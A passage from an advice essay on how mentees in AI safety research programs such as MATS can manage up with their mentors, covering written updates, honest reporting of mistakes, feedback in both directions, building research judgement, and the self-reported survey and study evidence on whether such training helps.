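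The two preferences are fairly easy to reconcile because both require the mentee to write something clear before the meeting. A mentee can share the link the evening before and still open with a recap for a mentor who hasn't read anything. The mentee can add results from an overnight run to the backup slides in the morning. If the mentor does read ahead, the mentee can hold back the ranked next steps until the meeting and ask the mentor to add any ideas of their own first.

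### How long preparation takes

Perez estimates that an agenda takes 5 to 10 minutes to think through, or up to an hour if the mentee has a lot to explain or plot. Chua at first spent one to two days on the slides for a meeting, but with practice he got this down to half a day. For a SPAR mentee working ten hours a week, even half a day is about 40% of their time, so two or three good slides would be a more sensible target.

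Chua thinks the time was worth it, partly because making slides improved his experiments. He saw from large error bars that he needed more samples, and sometimes he realized that he was missing a control. That is only one person's recollection, but it suggests drafting the main slide early in the week, while there is still time to run a missing control. Mentees can also save time by having a coding agent make the graphs, as the Team Shard mentee did, provided they check the numbers.

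Chua also benefited from asking a friend to review his slides and point out anything confusing. He especially recommends asking someone with the same mentor, who can better predict what the mentor will ask.

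## Disagreement, too little mentoring, and the evidence that managing up helps

Reports and agendas only help if mentees include the bad news, and mentees have understandable reasons to leave it out.

### Why mentees hide problems

The mentor may have a lot of influence over the mentee's next job. The Team Shard mentee, who arrived at MATS without a PhD or formal research experience, advises people in a similar position not to apply for jobs during the program, because he thinks working towards a good reference from the mentor is a far better use of the time. Mentors' evaluations also count towards selection for the extension, according to MATS's 2026 job description *Program Coordinator, Main Program*. MATS acknowledged in 2024 that this can discourage mentees from telling their mentors about problems.

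Embarrassment matters too. Benjamin and colleagues point out that it's hard to tell a professor you are confused about something you feel you should know. Silver, in *Lessons from My First 8 Years of Research*, recalls taking many months to feel comfortable asking even a few colleagues basic questions. Meanwhile, he built up a backlog of terms to look up after work.

Hiding a problem protects the mentee only until the mentor finds it, and the mentor may then doubt the mentee's other results. But reporting every small slip would waste the mentor's time. A sensible rule is to report any mistake that changes a result the mentor has seen or a decision the mentor has made, and just fix the rest.

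Suppose that on the day after the weekly meeting, the mentee on the sycophancy project finds an error in the chart they presented. They could post this:

> I need to correct yesterday's chart. I trained the overpraise model that scored 36% for twice as long as the others. Without it, the overpraise average falls from 31% to 29%, and the gap with the controls shrinks from six points to four. I'm retraining it tonight and will post the new result tomorrow. I've also written a check that compares all the models' settings before I plot anything.

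The mentor learns what changed, by how much, and what the mentee is doing about it. The Team Shard mentee mildly regrets not keeping a log of his mistakes. He repeated some of them when setting up experiments, each time believing he wouldn't do it again, and had to rerun otherwise sound experiments.

### Admitting confusion and doubt

In his 2022 post on career calls, Nanda says people often nod along to things that don't quite make sense to them because they want the mentor to feel good. He would rather they told him when he is going too fast, has misunderstood them, or is talking about something they don't care about. If they feel insecure about describing their understanding, they can start by saying they are probably missing some details. Nanda is also happy to hear that someone isn't convinced but can't explain why, because the two of them can then work out the reason together.

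This matters in a research meeting because a vague doubt may be the first sign of a problem in data that only the mentee has read. But Benjamin and colleagues say that a student who can easily look something up later should offer to move on.

When mentor and mentee still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, they can look for a result that would change one of their minds. Suppose the mentor wants to drop the sycophancy project because they think a four-point effect is too small to matter, while the mentee expects a larger effect on opinions than on arithmetic. They could agree to spend one day testing opinions and to stop if the gap is below ten points. Choosing the threshold beforehand makes it harder for either to reinterpret the result.

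### Feedback in both directions

Perez asks people to tell him as soon as possible if he could support them better, if they are having trouble with a collaborator, or if something is stopping them from doing their best work. Otherwise, he spends a lot of effort, often unsuccessfully, guessing whether they are happy and where they are stuck. He says that when one person sees something he could improve, others usually have the same thing in mind. A mentee's complaint may therefore help others too.

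It is easier for a mentor to act on a request than on a general complaint. "I'd like more guidance" leaves the mentor to work out what to change. A mentee could instead write:

> In the last two meetings we ran out of time before choosing my next experiment, and I guessed wrong both times. Could we start with that decision next week?

Mentors can find criticism uncomfortable to give. Nanda worries about hurting people, so he likes to know how blunt they want him to be, but he asks them not to invite harsh feedback unless they can take it. He also trusts praise more from people who are willing to criticize him. A regular one-to-one, like the one Perez holds every four weeks, is a good time to ask for criticism. A ten-week program has only two of these, so the mentee might use the one in week four, while there is still time to act on the answer, to ask, "What would you need to see from me to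 recommend me for the extension?"

### Predicting what the mentor would say

Perez thinks the main thing in learning from a mentor is to build a strong mental model of what they would say, including which next steps they would suggest and what they would criticize. Nanda gives similar advice in *My research process*, where he compares developing research taste to training a neural network with very little data. A mentor can give an informed answer immediately, so although it may be wrong, the mentee can collect many such answers in the time it takes to finish one project.

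A mentee can turn this into a weekly exercise:

1. Before the meeting, pick one or two real decisions. Write down your own choice, the choice you expect the mentor to make, and the reason for each.
2. Ask for the mentor's view before revealing your prediction.
3. If the answer surprises you, repeat the mentor's reasoning in your own words and ask what you have missed. Nanda calls this one of his most effective tactics for learning from people.
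4. Write down what the mentor noticed or knew that you didn't, and try to use it in the next decision.
5. Once you have the experimental results, record whose choice looks better.

In the sycophancy project, the mentee might have predicted that the mentor would approve the training run on encyclopedia passages, but the mentor instead wondered whether asking "Am I right?" encouraged the models to say yes. The mentee could conclude that they should look for a flaw in the test before training more models. The next time a result looks strange, they can check the wording of the question without waiting for the mentor to suggest it.

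The reasons matter more than the score, because one program provides too few predictions to measure improvement well. Someone who guesses between two options ten times has a 17% chance of getting at least seven right.

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggests a faster version for research ideas. The mentee lists some ideas, asks the mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings they still disagree with after thinking about them. Nanda recommends that mentees write down their own ratings first. Olah describes the feedback as noisy but much faster to get than by spending months on each idea. He thinks exercises like these have helped him and the occasional person he mentored, but he doesn't claim to be an expert.

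### Learning judgement without deferring

A mentee who predicts the mentor perfectly will also repeat all the mentor's mistakes. Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers and may have poor research taste. Olah quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who says most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because we hear less from people who ignored their mentors and failed. He suspects many PhD students would struggle to set their own research agenda from the start.

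The written exercise helps a mentee tell learning from deference because it records their own choice separately from their prediction of the mentor's. A mentee who is learning judgement can explain the mentor's reason, apply it to a problem the mentor hasn't seen, and describe a case where it wouldn't apply. A mentee who is only deferring may predict the mentor's choice correctly without being able to do any of these. If the mentee's choice and prediction start to match every week, they should check whether they still have a view of their own, for example by putting the same question to a researcher from a different field or research group. Olah also suggests asking how your research community has been wrong in the last few years.

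Confidence isn't proof of good judgement either. Nanda often mentors people who are too attached to flawed ideas and don't engage well with criticism, and he finds that seeing some of those ideas fail helps a lot. That's why the fifth step compares both people's choices with what happened.

### When the mentor is absent or a poor fit

In the winter 2023–24 MATS program, the median mentee reported that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. Some had much less. One remote mentee met their mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end, mostly to report progress, and got almost no help on Slack. Another realized too late that one of their two mentors wanted them only to code, not to think about the larger questions.

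A mentee in this position can try the following steps:

1. Propose one change to the format, such as starting with decisions, replacing a group meeting with a one-to-one, or using written comments when the mentor can't attend. One MATS mentor switched to one-to-ones after a research manager passed on feedback from the mentees.
2. Ask for extra time for a particular purpose, such as 30 minutes to choose between two datasets. One mentee who had wanted more career advice admitted that they hadn't asked for much, and felt sure their mentor would have been happy to give it.
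3. Find other people who can provide what is missing. Even a mentor with very little time may be able to introduce a co-mentor, as the remote mentee's mentor did with other helpful people. Perez recommends that full-time mentees meet other collaborators at least once a week, besides the meeting he attends.
4. Go to the research manager with specifics, such as "My mentor cancelled two of our last three meetings, and I've waited eight days for a decision about the dataset." Explain what you have tried and what you want to happen.

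If the first two steps haven't helped after two weeks, it is time to involve the research manager, because two weeks is a fifth of a ten-week program. Mentees can contact other people at the same time, whether or not the mentor has failed. They should skip the first three steps and go to program staff about harassment, threats or pressure to misreport results.

In *About my Job*, the former London research manager describes removing anything sensitive from meeting notes before sharing them with mentors. Other managers may not do this, so a mentee should ask what the manager will pass on before telling them something private. MATS also employs community managers, whose duties include one-to-one meetings, emotional support and talking through challenges, according to *Community Manager (London)*. In 2024, MATS said mentees could also talk to the community manager about conflicts with their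 mentors.

### What managing up cannot repair

Good agendas don't give a mentor more time. In the winter 2023–24 program, 95% of mentors said that taking on another mentee would mean less progress on their own projects. Managing up also can't give a mentor expertise, make them honest, or remove their power over the mentee's reference. A program may have to provide another mentor, and a mentee shouldn't assume that a failed mentorship is their own fault.

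A mismatch of interests is also hard to fix. Olah has met PhD students who try to turn their interests into something their adviser will accept, and he thinks this produces ideas that are good compromises but poor research. He recommends either moving to a better environment or temporarily adopting the group's interests and trying to show good taste within them. In a ten-week program, adopting the group's interests will usually be more practical.

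### Who should write reports to the mentor?

Research managers began as an experiment with Perez's mentees in autumn 2023. MATS had previously offered optional support sessions, and its staff didn't usually meet with mentors. In the new system, a research manager met each mentee every week and asked how the project was going, what was slowing it down, how much computing power they needed, and whether they had feedback for Perez. The manager summarized the answers in a weekly report. Perez said these reports provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins.

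When MATS described this change in its 2024 review of the winter program, a commenter suggested that mentees should gradually take over the reports, with the research manager's help. The commenter thought communicating well with mentors was one of the most important soft skills for research, and that mentees would learn it by practising. A MATS staff member agreed that managing up was very important but didn't want to spend much of the ten-week main phase teaching it, because mentees were already extremely short of time and could learn general skills elsewhere. They suggested a workshop near the end of the main phase, or practice during the extension. A research manager who had written reports for Perez had compromised by asking mentees to edit them before they went out.

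Staff reports save mentees' time and also give mentors a second source of information, a benefit that neither side of the exchange mentioned. One mentor liked having this in case there was something the mentee wouldn't say directly. The mentor loses that check if the mentee writes everything. A good compromise would be for the mentee to report on the research and the manager to raise separately any concerns the mentee has agreed to share.

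MATS still provides this support. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* promises each mentee a dedicated research manager. *Research Manager*, a MATS job description updated in October 2026, lists duties that include leading research meetings and helping mentees and mentors coordinate, but doesn't specify who writes the reports. In London in 2025, managers could summarize notes for mentors or help mentees present results themselves. Mentees should therefore ask in the first week who will write to the mentor and whether they can read the report first.

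### What the MATS surveys measured

Mentees in the winter 2023–24 MATS program rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called it the most valuable part of the program. The median mentee thought research management had given them ten extra productive hours and helped them accomplish 10% more. These two answers don't fit together well, since ten hours is only 2.5% of a ten-week program at 40 hours a week. Mentees may have meant that research managers helped them choose better work as well as do more of it, but MATS considered the two questions functionally similar. The difference suggests that people find such gains hard to estimate.

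In 2024, MATS also surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Alumni generally got less from mentors who had very limited time or less mentoring experience. The survey supports the advice to seek help from other mentees, but it doesn't show whether managing up can compensate for a mentor's lack of time.

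All these figures are self-reported. MATS had no comparison group of similar mentees without a research manager, and instead asked mentees to imagine how much they would have accomplished without one. The surveys also asked about the support mentees received, not how they managed their mentors, so the results can't show whether sending better updates helped.

### Studies of mentee training

Universities have tried to teach something close to managing up. In *Mentoring up for early career investigators*, Sancheznieto, Asquith and colleagues (2024) evaluated a course where participants practised communicating with mentors, agreeing on expectations and asking for what they needed. Most participants were assistant professors, postdocs or graduate students. The study covered 26 workshops, most of them four or eight hours long. Of the 354 people who completed the training, 183 answered at least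 part of a survey and let the researchers use their data.

About 88% of respondents said the course was a valuable use of their time, and 77% had changed or planned to change how they worked with their mentors. They also reported statistically significant improvements in every skill on the survey (p < 0.001). But they rated both their earlier and their current skills just after finishing the course. People who have spent a day on a course may remember themselves as less skilled than they were, and people who disliked it may not have answered the survey. The researchers had no control group and didn't measure whether mentors noticed a difference or whether participants' research improved. They had adapted the skills questionnaire from one about mentors and were still validating the new version.

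Sancheznieto and colleagues also cite an evaluation of *Entering Research*, a related course for students. Those who took it reported greater gains in research skills, knowledge and confidence than students who did research without it. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence, but the gains were self-reported. The course also taught both research and mentorship skills, so the evaluation can't isolate the effect of managing up. In *Leveraging a collaborative consortium model of mentee/mentor training to foster career progression*, 87% of postdocs said that "Mentoring-Up" training had helped them and that they had already used it, but they were referring to how they mentored their own students.

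Randomized trials are possible in mentoring research. Weber-Main, Shanedling and colleagues (2019) tested training for mentors in *A randomized controlled pilot study of the University of Minnesota mentoring excellence*. *Academia Is a Very Unforgiving Space* describes a trial at 25 institutions that compared usual support with a program of mid-career mentors, networking and writing courses. Neither trial tested whether teaching mentees to manage up improves their research.

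An AI safety program could test this by randomly assigning some mentees to the training and asking reviewers who don't know which mentees were trained to rate everyone's research. MATS planned for 120 mentees in summer 2026, which would allow 60 in each group. At the usual 5% significance level, a trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation. An effect that large would lift an average mentee above roughly 70% of the untrained group. Smaller effects would be harder to detect, especially because mentees in the same stream share mentors and may therefore have similar results. A program would probably need to combine several cohorts to find out whether a few hours of training makes a modest difference.
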